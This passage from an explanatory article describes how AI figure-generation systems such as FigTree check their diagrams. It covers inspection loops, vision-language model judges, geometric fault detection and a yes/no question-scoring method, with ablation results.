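Like computed anchors, the ports let whoever draws an arrow know where both ends belong. When each connection was drawn in two halves, one with each piece, the average rating of the figures fell from 8.38 to 7.03 out of 10. Removing the inspection loop instead lowered it to 7.86, mostly because the rendering was worse.

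The loop's benefit depended heavily on Gemini's checklist of common faults and repairs, which the researchers had compiled from earlier drawings. When Gemini inspected drawings without the checklist, the rating was 4.43, far below the rating with no inspection. If that result is reliable, an inspector with vague standards can make a drawing worse by requesting bad repairs.

A vision-language model gave all these ratings, and such judges can be inconsistent. In a second test, a judge compared generated figures with the papers' original figures, counting a win as 1 and a tie as half. FigTree scored 59.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.8% when it wrote each figure in one go. OpenAI's image generator GPT-Image-2 scored 1.4%, although its rating in the first kind of test was 8.28, almost as high as FigTree's. Neither test measured how far the arrows were from their boxes.

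Inspectors may also have instructions to ignore small errors. *GVR-Coder* (2026), a system for drawing document and meeting graphics, instructs its inspecting model that misalignment of a few pixels needs no repair. This is sensible for a readable slide, but the loop will then leave a three-pixel gap between an arrow and its box.

### What software can prove

A program can detect some faults with certainty from the coordinates alone. Suppose the label in box B is 130 pixels wide and centred at x = 340. It runs from 275 to 405, while the box runs from 280 to 400, so the label sticks out by 5 pixels on each side. This result holds only for the font that the browser used. The program can detect the fault but can't choose how to fix it, as the table shows.

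| Fault | How software detects it | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the drawing is off the canvas | It compares the outermost edges with the canvas | Whether to shrink the drawing or enlarge the canvas |
| A label sticks out of its box | It measures the rendered text | Whether to shorten the text, wrap it or widen the box |
| An arrow stops short | It measures the distance to the anchor | Whether the arrow should attach there |
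| Two shapes overlap | It compares their edges | Whether the overlap is deliberate, like a badge on a corner |
| A connection is missing | It compares the arrows with a list | Whether the list is right |

The last row matters most in ordinary use. Researchers running a test know which boxes should be connected, but a user usually supplies only a description, so the checker has to rely on the plan that the model made from that description. If the description puts "Approval" between "Payment" and "Delivery" but the plan connects "Payment" directly to "Delivery", a drawing that follows the plan passes every geometric check.

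A checker can also penalise a correct drawing because its code is unusual, as *VFIG* acknowledges of its own rule-based scores. For instance, a program that looks only for rectangles won't find a box drawn as four separate lines. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by rewarding code that uses standard shapes, which also makes the diagram easier for a person to edit.

For requirements that no formula covers, Liang and colleagues ask a vision-language model many small questions in place of one large one. Their software splits the description into single requirements, such as "Is an apple present?" and "Is the apple red?", and scores each answer:

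score = probability of yes / (probability of yes + probability of no)

If one requirement depends on another, the software multiplies the dependent requirement's score by (1 + the other's score) / 2. For example, if an apple scores 0.2 for being present, its colour score falls by 40%. On 1,327 pairs of real drawings, this method agreed with the final human verdict 88.0% of the time, about as often as a single human judge did (87.5%). This method and the nine other measures in the comparison were all less accurate when the worse drawing came from the stronger model, possibly because they favour a polished style even when the drawing is less faithful to the description.
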